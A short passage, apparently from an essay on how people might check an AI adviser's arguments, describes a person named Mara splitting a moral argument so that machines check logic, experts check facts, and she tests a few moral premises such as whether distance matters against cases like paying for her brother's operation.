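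If a machine checked the steps in the adviser's argument, and people who knew the subject checked the factual premises, Mara might only have to judge three or four moral premises, such as the claim that distance makes no difference to how much a person's suffering matters. These would be short enough for her to think about properly. She could ask what they imply in cases she feels sure of, such as paying for her brother's operation. If they imply that she shouldn't pay, she would have to give up a premise or change her mind about the operation, and the adviser could probably argue convincingly for either.
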